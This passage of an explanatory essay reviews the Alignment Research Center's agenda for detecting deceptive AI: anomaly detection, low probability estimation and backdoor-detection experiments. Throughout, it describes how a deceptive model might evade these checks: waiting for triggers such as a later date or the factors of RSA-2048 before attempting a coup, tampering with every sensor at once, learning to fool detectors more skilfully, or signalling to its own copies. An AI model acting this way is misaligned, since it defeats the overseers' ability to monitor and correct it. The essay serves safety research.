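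An estimator of rare failures has a harder task than this defender, because it must assess the model before any trigger appears. Christiano and colleagues note that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 how to plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect without a triggering input, even with full access to the weights. An estimator that used only finished weights and reliably assigned a higher risk to such models would contradict that result. The defender in both papers can't watch the backdoor being planted, so the papers support ARC's view that finished weights may not be enough, but they don't show that watching training would be enough.

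### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Learning from real data causes a further difficulty, even if nobody hides anything. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The network contains no further explanation, because the reasons lie in American politics. Matolcsi thinks ARC's plan is most likely to fail on empirical regularities like this one. An explanation has to take some of them as given, but it might then also take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to. Such an explanation would not help detect deceptive alignment.

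The Alignment Research Center (ARC) used to make this worse by counting the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess as an empirical regularity, although it follows from the rules of the game. A 2026 reply to Matolcsi (apparently by Christiano, since its writer had just returned to ARC) abandons that view. Under the new view, everything that follows from computation needs an explanation, and only facts about the data can be taken as given.

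According to the reply, a preference for simple facts should keep good behaviour out of the second category. A tiny fraction of the model's parameters can represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". Treating the model's good behaviour as a fact about the data would require claiming that the inputs on which it misbehaves never occur. A description of those inputs would be about as complicated as the model itself. A method that looks for simple facts should therefore reject this claim and derive the good behaviour from simpler facts and the model's internal workings.

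Another option would be to define the inputs formally, using a second network that turns random numbers into realistic text. The probability of a catastrophe would then be a purely mathematical quantity. But the second network would have learned from real text, so its behaviour would depend on the same kind of unexplained facts. In the original discussion, ARC's side conceded that no realistic application could avoid such facts.

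### Deciding what to explain

Matolcsi's next example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But the explainer would have to rediscover Newton's theory to produce it, and could use up its compute on such discoveries before it reached anything related to deception. Deciding where to direct the explainer's compute is called capacity allocation, and Matolcsi knew of no good way to do it. ARC had considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector to the parts of the model that affect it, but had no concrete method.

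In the discussion of Matolcsi's objections, a commenter suggested that ordinary training already solves this problem. Gradient descent finds a workable balance between the facts a language model memorises and those it derives, without anyone specifying which are which, and a good objective for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi answered that training rewards whatever improves performance. A deceptive plan might not improve performance, so the explainer would have to explain it while ignoring many other details that also don't affect performance.

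The 2026 reply claims that explaining the computation no longer requires capacity allocation. It replaces the single estimator G with a family G_m, where m is the computing budget. The explanation π describes all the structure that training put into the network and should help with typical questions about it. For a network with a trillion parameters, π would also have roughly a trillion. π leaves out unstructured details, and the estimator captures more of them as m increases. Presumably, the explainer would record the facts about apples and the Moon separately, as the model does, and would not need to look for gravity. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC would give up on any method that didn't scale as well as training.

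According to the reply, a question that takes n bits to specify may need n additional bits of advice. Asking for the probability of a catastrophe requires specifying a catastrophe detector, which may itself be a large model. The additional advice could therefore be about as long as the detector's description.

According to the reply, the explainer must also choose which facts about the data to learn, ideally roughly the same ones as the model. Training minimises the model's loss, a measure of its error, so the model learned whatever reduced that loss. An explainer that learned every fact needed to predict the loss should therefore have learned at least as much as the model. Nobody has tested this, and it would have to work even for facts that mattered in only a few training examples.

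### Tools and other agents

A model's success depends partly on things outside it. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation has to cover something about web pages or human nature. ARC used to hold that an explanation needs to contain only the knowledge the model has. Matolcsi couldn't see how this fitted with ARC's other aim of explaining the model's real success rather than its beliefs about its success.

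The reply treats these as further facts about the environment, such as the fact that a calculator returns correct results. A learned model would represent them and be trained to predict quantities the explanation needs. The explanation would still be about the real success rate, but it would combine learned facts about the tools with a mechanistic analysis of the network.

Other agents are harder to treat this way. People expect to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and want the shelves to be full, without knowing how it gets there. Matolcsi argues that any short explanation of a world full of agents must rely on their competence and goals in this way. But if the explanation is only that a competent AI wants a security camera to show a diamond, it can't distinguish an AI that guards the diamond from one that tampers with the camera. The same problem arises if the AI hires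 people or builds another AI to do the job.

The reply largely agrees with him on this point. If a model builds another AI, both the model and its developers will be uncertain whether the new system is safe, and ARC doesn't promise that it will be. An assurance about one model would therefore not cover the systems that model creates.

Matolcsi welcomed the reply but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. ARC thinks it could test its treatment of data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. It can't yet explain the 432-parameter network, which is one such case.

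### Learning the inputs from samples

Analysing a model's weights cannot determine how often people will ask it for homework help or relationship advice. Somebody has to measure this from samples, which means assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Mechanistic estimates are supposed to avoid that assumption, but Winer applies this rule only to the model. Gradient descent has optimised the model's weights to make it look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised the process that generates the data in this way, so he considers it safe to learn about the data from samples.

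His simplest example has an input x that follows a normal distribution with a known variance but an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and a model fails whenever x is greater than 3, which happens about once in 740 inputs. If we count failures in 1,000 samples, the typical error is about 86% of the true rate. If we instead use the same samples to estimate the mean and calculate the failure rate from it, the typical error is only about 10%. We would need to count failures in about 69,000 samples to be that accurate.

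The improvement comes from knowing that the distribution is normal. If one input in 500 instead came from a different source and always exceeded 3, the true failure rate would be about two and a half times higher. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about two of these inputs, and they would hardly change the estimated mean. Sampling gives little information about rare inputs, just as testing gives little information about rare failures. When rare inputs cause the rare failures, the method therefore depends on prior assumptions about the data.

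Winer's premise also has exceptions. He mentions one, data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to influence the model. Jailbreaks are another, because attackers search for inputs that make a particular model fail.

Text written by other models is a less obvious exception. Models read web pages that other models wrote, and they exchange messages with other agents, including copies of themselves. The models that write this text have been through the same kind of optimisation that makes Winer unwilling to trust samples of a model's behaviour. If two copies of a deceptive model had a signal that they never used in testing, samples of their messages would not reveal it. Treating their messages as natural data would therefore mean trusting the model's past behaviour.

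Christiano notes in *Returning to ARC* that predicting which of two AIs will win a game of chess requires understanding both. This suggests that an estimate for a model that reads another model's output also needs an explanation of the other model. A developer might be able to explain copies of its own model, though it would have to analyse the whole exchange between them. It would have no record of how a competitor's model was trained, and if ARC is right about obfuscation, the finished weights might not be enough to explain that model even if the competitor shared them.

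## Detecting when a good output has an unusual cause

ARC has proposed another use for explanations, called mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks each output as the model produces it and flags those that look normal but come from a different mechanism than usual. Low probability estimation gives one figure for a whole distribution of inputs, before the model is in use. Like any estimate of how often a model will fail, it depends on a forecast of the inputs the model will meet. An anomaly detector needs no such forecast, and it would not need a catastrophe detector either, because it looks for a change in how the model arrives at good-looking outputs. But each warning is about a single output, and somebody has to act on it in time.

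Factories use a simpler form of the idea. They can reject any widget whose measurements are far from the average without knowing what is wrong with it, as Mark Xu explained in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. ARC wants to apply the same rule to a model's reasoning. A model is anomalous in this sense if it switches to a different method on an ordinary-looking sum, but not if it uses the method it learned in training to add larger numbers than it has ever seen.

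### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from ARC's 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) A diamond lies in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any proposed action. The owner chooses actions for which the model predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. They could show one because the diamond is still there, or because someone has tampered with the cameras or left a fake.

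A picture of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels that stays the same over time and agrees across several cameras. Something in the model must account for its predicting this pattern so often. Perhaps it calculates how light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the predicted pictures stay the same, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable, so this explanation no longer applies. The procedure has four steps:

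1. Collect trusted data, on which the model predicts well and the diamond appears safe because it is safe.
2. Find an explanation π of why the model so often predicts a safe-looking diamond on these data.
3. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on a new input, ask whether π accounts for that prediction too.
4. If it does not, block the action and investigate.

The third step needs care because π may contain many mechanisms, including tampering if it had some small probability on the trusted data. Suppose locks account for 70% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, guards for 29.9% and tampering for 0.1%. The owner doesn't know which mechanism is bad, but is confident that bad ones account for less than 1% in total. ARC would consider every part of π that still accounts for at least 99% of the cases. Locks and guards together account for 99.9%, so the test can leave out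 tampering, and it then flags any new prediction that depends on tampering. Leaving out guards would bring the total below 99%, so predictions that depend on them pass.

The test fails if there are many good mechanisms and each is rare. If 1,000 mechanisms are equally common, each accounts for 0.1% of cases, so the test could leave out any one of them and would flag every input. The owner would then need a limit far below 1%, and trusted data clean enough to justify it.

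Two mechanisms might also be different but infeasible to tell apart. Number theory has a case that comes close. If n is prime, then n divides xⁿ − x for every whole number x. The same is true, for a different reason, of some numbers that are not prime, such as 561. Efficient tests can tell these numbers from primes, and in the discussion of the proposal, ARC's side knew of no clear case where telling two mechanisms apart was infeasible. But ARC later proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are infeasible to detect even given the trigger.

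### Rare events from a familiar distribution

Filan describes a deceptive model that is trained for only 40 days. It checks the date, behaves well before day 50 and then tries to take over. Xu answers that any explanation of its good behaviour must include the fact that the date check always gives the same result during training. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation no longer applies, so the detector can raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the model is about to do.

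The same rule would raise an alarm the first time that date appears in the input of a harmless model trained before 2024. Xu thinks developers could tolerate these false alarms as long as the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. They would inspect each flagged case and add the harmless ones to the trusted data. He expects a false alarm rate of around one in a million with a million trusted samples.

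That figure is about right for any one mechanism, since a much more common one would probably have appeared already. But there may be many rare mechanisms. If 10,000 of them appeared exactly once in the million samples, the standard Good–Turing estimate is that about 1% of new inputs will involve a mechanism that has never appeared. The number of alarms therefore depends on how finely an explanation divides the model's reasoning into mechanisms, which nobody has specified.

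### When a slow model defines the right answer

Anomalies are easier to define when a trusted model determines the right answer. ARC calls this easier case safe distillation. The developers trust a slow model T and train a faster model U to give the same answers. U may be deceptive and give T's answers only until it recognises that training is over. The task is to detect when U's answer differs from the one T would give, in about the time U takes to run and without running T. This could work in principle because U had to work out T's answers during training, so the information should be somewhere inside U.

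As David Matolcsi recalls the plan, ARC would look for parts of U and T that play equivalent roles, then use those parts of U to predict T's answer. In his chess counterexample, T is the minimax algorithm, which follows every continuation to the end of the game and would take exponential time, and U is a strong neural network that often chooses the same moves from learned patterns. Matolcsi can't imagine matching those patterns to parts of an exhaustive search, and without a match ARC would have no way to detect when U plays a bad move on purpose. He expects the same problem in more realistic cases, such as when T reasons at length in words and U answers in one pass. If the models can search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree must also include empirical regularities about the outside world.

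The chess example is a strong objection to matching parts, but it doesn't rule out other methods of detection. If someone could explain why U's evaluation of a position predicts who will win, they could check whether U's move agrees with that evaluation. But this explanation would be as hard to find as any other explanation of a trained network. T would define the right answer but wouldn't help much in finding the explanation. Matolcsi says most of ARC's theoretical work in his time there assumed something like T or a catastrophe detector.

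### Harmless novelty

Without a trusted model, only the trusted data define what is normal. Matolcsi imagines a case where nanobots never appear in those data, but a robber later sends a swarm of them to take the diamond. The AI shoots them down with a swarm it builds itself, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that does not appear in the trusted data. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this case and exclude tampering.

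His colleagues agreed that a method based only on examples would flag the nanobots. They expected false alarms only in outlandish cases, while he expected them whenever a robber brought a new type of drill. ARC had acknowledged in 2022 that if nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever defence is as new relative to that data as tampering is. A detector that blocks both would still let the AI do familiar things very well, but it would block new things when people most need them, such as a cure for a disease that nobody has cured.

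Xu's solution is to apply the test to only part of the causal chain. The diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, because it is there, but it is allowed to be there for any reason. ARC expresses this with a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond.

Suppose the diamond is in place half the time, the camera shows it half the time, and the plate registers its weight half the time. If the two sensors were independent, both would indicate that the diamond is there a quarter of the time, but they both do so half the time. The explanation must account for this correlation, which arises because the diamond causes both readings. Faults might occasionally affect either sensor, but two faults at once are so rare that an explanation can ignore that case and still account for nearly all the trusted data. ARC tests whether some such explanation accounts for each sensor's reading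 on the new input but not for their agreement. If one does, the agreement may come from tampering.

Xu illustrates this with five levers that cost a dollar each to flip. Flipping the first three together builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the plate register one. An AI that looks for the cheapest way to satisfy both sensors will flip levers 4 and 5. The test flags that plan because the explanation can omit simultaneous faults. It accepts the wall because the wall affects the sensors through the diamond, and the explanation must include the link from the diamond to both sensors.

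### Half-finished tampering

Matolcsi describes the repair more simply, in terms of how fragile tampering is. If lever 5 fails, the camera shows a diamond but the plate registers nothing. If lever 3 fails, there is no wall, so the robber takes the diamond and both sensors show that it is gone. Removing part of an honest plan can therefore lead to a bad outcome, but it doesn't make the sensors disagree. An overseer could remove various parts of the AI's plan and check whether a prediction model ever predicts that the sensors will disagree.

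This fails if one action leads to tampering with all the sensors. For example, the AI might hire people or build another AI to do it. The tampering then happens either completely or not at all, so the overseer never sees it partly done. Xu replied to a similar objection from Filan that the explanation must go into more detail than the AI's intention and cover what happens to each sensor. Someone could then remove the part about one sensor. But an explanation that describes hired people only by their skill and goals has no such part to remove.

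The check can also wrongly flag an honest AI. Suppose the robber tries to tamper with every camera and the AI defends them all. If we remove half of the AI's actions, the robber gets to half of the cameras and the pictures don't match, just as they wouldn't if the AI had been tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution to it.

The number of possible removals also grows exponentially. A plan with 100 actions has about 10^30 subsets, though Matolcsi expects that an efficient search could get around this. He is more troubled by going from removing actions to removing parts of an explanation. An explanation of how the AI protected the diamond might include the fact that gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted pictures would still be consistent without it. He supports experiments that delete parts of a plan or add noise to a model's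 activations to look for signs of deception, but these don't require heuristic explanations.

### A deceptive model's usual reason

Novelty causes false alarms, but a deceptive model could also cause missed alarms. Matolcsi points out that such a model always does whatever will gain it the most power in the long run, so it behaves well in training and later betrays us for the same reason. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to include harmless novelty, it may also include the pursuit of power.

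ARC hopes that the two behaviours differ at a lower level. The model's outputs on the trusted data vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it acts against its developers, the outputs change because that decision changes. This distinction is reasonable if the decision was constant in the trusted data, like the check for day 50. If the model had already committed small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed, the decision varied in the trusted data too, and an explanation of those data would include that variation. The method therefore requires that the trusted data contain no sabotage, which the developers may be unable to verify. Xu raised this problem in the interview, and said that it was complicated and that he didn't quite know the answer.

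After a correct alarm, developers can shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. However, ARC notes that shutting down a model, like blocking an action, could sometimes itself be catastrophic.

### Where the proposal stands

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) devoted about a third of its research to using explanations for anomaly detection. Xu said in 2023 that the most likely outcome was that none of it would work, but that if any of it did, he expected it to solve both deceptive alignment and sensor tampering. In ARC's 2026 overview, Michael Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his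 colleagues remain optimistic. The procedure he describes is to explain why the model's loss is low in general, then detect when a low loss on a particular input has a different cause. ARC is now working on the first step.

Other researchers have worked on the problem without a definition. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposes building a series of increasingly hard test cases and better methods for them. Most tests use models with backdoors, because the experimenter then knows which outputs have an unusual cause. For simple backdoors, *What progress have we made on automated auditing* calls it "pretty easy" to recognise a triggering input by fitting a normal distribution to a model's activations and looking for outliers.

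### Models with two ways of answering

In a subtler test, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained language models to answer questions as accurately as possible when the prompt began with "Alice", and by a fixed but unreliable method when it began with "Bob". A detector given only Alice's answers then had to pick out Bob's. A simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

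The detector might simply have noticed the unfamiliar name. To address this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) gave each character 16 names in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fitted their detectors to easy questions with four of Alice's names, then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names for each character. No detector worked on every task. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC averaged over detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on five others.

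The second group of results is less damaging than it looks. On three of those five tasks the model had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was nothing to detect. On a fourth, about the populations of cities, the correct answers happened to switch from yes on the easy questions to no on the hard ones. The clearest failure is on the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, where Llama had learned Bob's method but the average AUROC was only 0.53. For Mistral 7B it was 0.49.

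Bob's method sometimes gives the right answer, and those cases are the closest to the diamond that appears safe for the wrong reason. Johnston and colleagues scored them separately. A detector that looks for isolated points among the activations had an average AUROC of 0.84 on Mistral when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.81 when they disagreed. On Llama it was about 0.76 in both cases. So detectors can identify an unusual cause even when the output doesn't reveal it, but they make many mistakes.

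### Comparing mechanisms by changing the weights

These detectors use activations, which are indirect evidence of the mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly criticizes current methods for splitting networks into parts because they show which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms in the weights are active.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that makes many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, it measures how well the model still reproduces its original outputs on the new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages the output on one should also damage the output on the other, so their scores should correlate. The method flags a new input whose scores correlate only weakly with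 those of the trusted inputs.

They rated defences for image classifiers on a scale where 0.5 means the defence does nothing and 1 means it stops a fully successful attack without losing accuracy. When 5% of the training images carried the backdoor, their method averaged 0.93 and the best of seven others averaged 0.83. When 0.1% did, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. For the methods that check inputs one at a time, they chose the alarm threshold that gave the best rating, which a real user couldn't do without knowing which inputs were attacks.

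On language models, the new method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. In one test, the model gave abusive answers whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best activation-based detector. In another test, the model had been trained so that an activation-based detector would miss the backdoor. The new method scored 1.00, and the other detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91. The training didn't target the new method, though, so the result doesn't show that the method would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

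The method reacts to harmless novelty as well as to backdoors. Keenan and colleagues report, as a further success, that it separates house numbers from the animals and vehicles that an image classifier was trained on. For an AI that has to respond to new situations, this is the nanobot problem again. The method also needs trusted inputs, and when 5% of these contained the same backdoor trigger, the AUROC of one version on images fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

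The method takes about 26 seconds per answer for a model with eight billion parameters, on one high-end processor. At that rate, the processor would need more than 800 years to check a billion answers. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening the answers first with an activation-based detector that needs less compute, but an attack that evades this detector would then never reach the better one. False alarms are another obstacle when failures are rare. If a model misbehaves once in a million uses and a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal outputs, the developer will have to examine about 10,000 false alarms for every real failure.

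## What a low estimate would justify

If the Alignment Research Center (ARC) succeeds, a developer could accurately estimate the probability that her model will set off a catastrophe detector on a given distribution of inputs. She could treat the estimate as a probability and release the model if it is low enough, or use it as a training signal and adjust the model until it falls, without relying on its exact value. Matolcsi draws this distinction in his critique of low probability estimation, one of three critical posts that ARC recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

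A release decision needs the number to be roughly right in absolute terms. Training only needs it to fall when the model becomes safer.

### Which inputs the estimate covers

The relevant inputs for a release decision are those that real users will send. Matolcsi imagines an analysis showing that a model acts catastrophically on any prompt that is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. As with the detector's three conditions, the probability that a prompt has all three properties depends on whether the properties are independent, and people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones. Analysing the weights more closely may not show whether the properties are correlated, because that depends on the people who write the prompts.

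ARC holds that the estimator only needs the information the model has. If the model has learned that the properties tend to occur together, the explanation should include that fact. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but doubts that the estimate would then have much practical use. A model that turns hostile on certain rare prompts probably has no information about how often it will receive them, so an estimator limited to the model's information couldn't predict the rate either. This might be tolerable in a chatbot, but not in a model that controls critical infrastructure or a military unit.

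One alternative is to choose a distribution so broad that it must include the dangerous inputs. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center suggested adding noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, every possible input has some probability, but for most inputs it is extremely small. If a prompt is 1,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability of any particular prompt is about 1 in 10^4,700. Nearly all such prompts are gibberish, and a model's failure rate on gibberish is weak evidence about its failure rate in use.

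Another suggestion is to treat the red team as a distribution. Its methods turn random choices into test inputs, so the estimator could estimate the chance that the team would ever find a failure, even if it has not yet found one. This would get more information from the same red team, but it would still miss any input that the team's methods could never produce. At Hilton's 2025 talk, someone asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be representative of an adversarial one. He replied that any adversarial training has to produce plausible situations, but said he wasn't sure this was a very good answer.

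The inputs also include whatever the model encounters while it works. Another listener objected that realistic failures would involve long interactions. Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover whole sequences of outputs, including calls to tools such as Python, and said this sounded "kind of scarily ambitious".

### Doubt about the estimator

Suppose the developer has the right inputs and the estimate is 10^-12, which would mean a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe in a billion uses. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the analysis missed a trigger and the true rate is one in a million. In that case a catastrophe is practically certain, so the overall chance is about 1.1%. Reducing the estimate to 10^-20 would only bring this down to about 1%. Once the estimate is low enough, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the method is wrong, which a lower estimate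 doesn't reduce.

The developer therefore also needs to know how often the estimator fails. By the same 3/n rule that limits ordinary testing, showing that it fails on fewer than 1% of models would take correct estimates on about 300 models. Researchers would have to know each model's rate of rare failures independently of the estimator. They could plant triggers in models to get a known rate, but a trigger that arose in training might be harder to find than a planted one.

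### Who defines a catastrophe

The estimate also depends on the detector. Hilton said in his talk that even a complete solution to the estimation problem would leave open how to define the catastrophe. The definition Winer gives in the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview includes indirect risks, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor, which then attempts a coup. The sabotage might be a few lines of ordinary-looking code, and a detector would have to identify their eventual consequences.

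If the model can usually fool the detector, a low estimate is poor evidence of safety, but it could still be useful as a training signal. ARC suggested in 2024 that even a robber who was skilled at tampering with the diamond's sensors might get caught once in a trillion attempts. Suppose a model tampers on one input in 100 and the detector notices one case of tampering in a trillion. The estimated probability of an alarm is then 10^-14. A developer who read this as the probability of a catastrophe would expect none in a billion uses, when there would be about ten million. Training the model to lower the estimate would reward it for tampering less often, but also for tampering more skilfully.

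ARC's planned remedy uses mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector C would be good enough that the model M could fool it only by deliberately working out how. A second program, A, would return 1 whenever C had found nothing wrong but for an unusual reason. According to the Alignment Research Center's 2025 account, training would then reduce

the average of max{ C(M(x)), A(x) }, with x drawn from D,

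so that an output has to look harmless, and for the usual reason, to count as safe. This makes the plan depend on anomaly detection, which still lacks a definition.

Winer also thinks the plan needs, in addition to a catastrophe detector, a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world by how good they are. This function may be too slow to use in practice. He says that in the best current ideas, the AI defers to its user's future self, or to its own guess about what an idealised version of that person would want, rather than to a written moral code. The version he finds most plausible is an AI that follows the user's current preferences on safety and on learning about the world, and leaves harder questions to the user's later judgment. The AI must not influence that judgment in its own favour, and Winer considers ensuring this a real technical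 problem. He calls the choice of target "the most neglected part of ARC's agenda" and doesn't expect ARC to be able to test any solution for years.

An estimate of catastrophic risk could be useful before anyone solves this wider problem, because recognising a doomsday device is easier than defining a good outcome. But a low estimate would show only that the model rarely behaves in the ways the detector's designers thought to forbid.

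### Training the number down

ARC's scheme for using the estimate in training is a form of adversarial training in which the adversary looks for distributions instead of individual inputs:

1. An adversary, which could be a language model, proposes a distribution D.
2. The estimator calculates the probability of a catastrophe when inputs come from D.
3. The adversary changes D to raise this probability.
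4. The developer changes the model's weights to lower it, and the process repeats.

The adversary never has to produce an input that causes a failure. Matolcsi thinks this could be promising even with far simpler tools than those ARC has in mind. The estimates could improve adversarial training without being accurate probabilities, although a worst-case guarantee would eventually require accurate ones.

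He doubts that the adversary's job is feasible. The adversary would have to describe a complicated distribution whose samples all look realistic, and guess that the model might misbehave somewhere in it, without being able to point to a case. At Hilton's talk, a listener compared this to predicting ice cream. Someone might foresee that humans would like sweet and fatty food, but not that it would be frozen.

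Matolcsi's other concern is "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people aim for it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of one in a million. Her estimator has random errors with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, which is within the range measured for current methods on small language models. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be around 6 in 10 billion. If she picks that version, she will think it is more than a thousand times safer than it is. Using gradient descent to lower the estimate would search far more versions, and each step would move toward a lower estimate.

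The errors may also be systematic. Training might replace a single trigger with three checks that all depend on the same sign. An estimator that missed this dependence would return a far lower probability, even though the model would be just as dangerous as before.

ARC hopes its explainer would record such changes as they happened. But the "train and explain" conjecture takes a training algorithm as given and claims that some explainer exists for it. The conjecture doesn't obviously cover a training algorithm that uses the explainer's output, because changing the explainer would then also change the training.

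A developer could keep a second estimator out of training and use it only for the release decision, much as researchers keep test data separate from training data. This would help against random errors, but two estimators based on the same theory would probably share their blind spots.

### A signal that nobody can fake

Testers might fool a model that waits for the year 2032 by faking the date well enough. Matolcsi describes a trigger that testers could not fake today, in an example he credits to Christiano. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. Suppose a deceptive model behaves well until it sees the two primes and then attempts a coup. Matolcsi expects people to eventually have enough computing power to find them. Seeing the primes would then show the model that this time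 had come, because no tester could have produced them earlier.

The probability of this signal is negligible under any distribution that the testers can sample from. If each factor of RSA-2048 has 1,024 bits, a random string of that length is one of them with a probability of about 1 in 10^308. Trying only primes of the right size makes a match little more than a thousand times as likely. Cleverer methods will also almost never produce the signal, as long as factoring RSA-2048 is infeasible. If testers could generate inputs that contained the factors once in a million tries, they could factor RSA-2048 by generating a few million inputs and checking each by multiplication.

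A perfectly accurate estimator would therefore return a tiny probability for this model, and training the model to lower that estimate would probably leave the plan intact. One version of the training scheme reduces the logarithm of the probability, so a fall from 10^-300 to 10^-310 counts as much as one from 10^-10 to 10^-20. But if the model also has a 10^-20 chance of causing a catastrophe in some other way, removing the RSA trigger changes the total by only about one part in 10^288, which is too small to affect any training process.

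ARC's partial answer is to use distributions that nobody can sample from. It is easy to describe "all inputs that contain two primes whose product is RSA-2048", and the signal appears in every such input. Hilton suggests the same for inputs that hash to a long string of zeros. An estimator that works from the weights might be able to use such a description, because it needs only the fact that the model's check will succeed, not the primes themselves. So the argument rules out every distribution that someone can sample from, but not every one that someone can describe.

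The adversary would still have to think of RSA-2048. A model could choose some other unsolved puzzle, or a detailed prediction about the future, and there are too many of these to try one by one. It might help to find the check inside the model and then ask what happens when it succeeds. A listener asked Hilton whether finding such a feature was the real goal and the probability a side issue. He answered that ARC sees the estimation problem as a way to motivate algorithms that search a model's structure. If the search finds the check, the developer learns about the danger whatever the probability, but a low estimate gives her no information about a check that the search missed.

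The estimator would also have to account for how the model verifies the signal. If the model runs several checks for deception, they will all pass together when someone really factors the number.

In its 2024 post, ARC concedes the main point, that widening the distribution will not catch every deceptive model, because a model may misbehave only on an input that the red team doesn't know about or can't produce. A footnote in the 2025 account lists RSA-2048 among several problems that seem easier to overcome than an unreliable detector or a slow estimator. Matolcsi says that ARC expects more sophisticated methods to deal with the RSA-2048 problem, but that he knows of no proposed solution. In his reply to Matolcsi's posts, Hilton listed small estimates being "lost in the noise" among the objections that worried him most, along with false alarms in anomaly detection and the difficulty of learning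 from real data.

### "As well as the model does"

ARC's general answer to all these difficulties is that an estimate doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms, as long as it reflects what the model knows about its own chances of causing a catastrophe. Matolcsi distinguishes two meanings of "knows", which lead to different problems.

In one sense, the knowledge the estimator needs is whatever information training used to shape the model. Suppose a model acts catastrophically when its input meets 100 conditions, each of which requires at least one of three bits to have a particular value. A random input meets any one condition with probability 7/8, so presuming independence gives (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. For randomly chosen conditions, this is the right average and a reasonable estimate. But if training chose the conditions so that the same bit, with the same value, satisfies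 all 100, then at least half of all inputs cause a catastrophe. ARC argues that the training process had the information needed to make this choice, so an equally efficient process that follows training should be able to use it too. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand the idea and says he still can't explain it.

Matolcsi tests it by asking how likely ChatGPT is to write at least 100 words ending with "I want to kill you" when prompted with ten random words from an English dictionary. The input distribution is known exactly, but a story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he sees no way to estimate their combined probability. If ChatGPT can also search the web while it writes, the probability depends on what it finds.

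Instead of waiting for the sentence to appear, someone with access to the model's output probabilities could get a better estimate by generating many openings, multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the remaining words after each one, and averaging the results. The average would still depend on rare openings that lead towards a threat, and finding those is the original problem again. The method also relies on sampling, whereas ARC wants to derive the answer from the weights.

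ARC could reply that the question is unfair, because an accidental sentence in a story is not a catastrophe the model chose. An estimator that was wrong about the sentence's probability by a factor of a million might still detect a model that was planning a catastrophe. But it is then unclear how to tell whether an estimator meets the standard. Training has certainly affected how often ChatGPT writes threats, through both the stories it learned from and the later safety training. Nobody has said how much of this effect the estimator must capture, or whether an estimate of 10^-9 would be acceptable if the true probability were 10^-12.

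The other, simpler meaning is the model's own estimate. A deceptive model planning a coup may have an estimate of how likely its signal is to appear, and a developer would very much like to know that number. For the RSA trigger, the developer would use the model's forecast instead of the negligible probability under a test distribution. ChatGPT presumably has no such belief about its chance of ending a story with a threat, so this meaning doesn't apply to the ten-word prompt.

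Matolcsi objects that extracting the forecast is just the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which low probability estimation was supposed to help solve. The belief is present in the model when it makes its plan, and he doesn't see how following probabilities through the layers for a whole distribution of inputs would reveal it. ARC also says in its 2024 post that the two problems are closely related. ARC's plan to add each fact to the explanation as the model learns it is meant to cover such beliefs, but it depends on an explainer that does not yet exist.

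### The odds that people give

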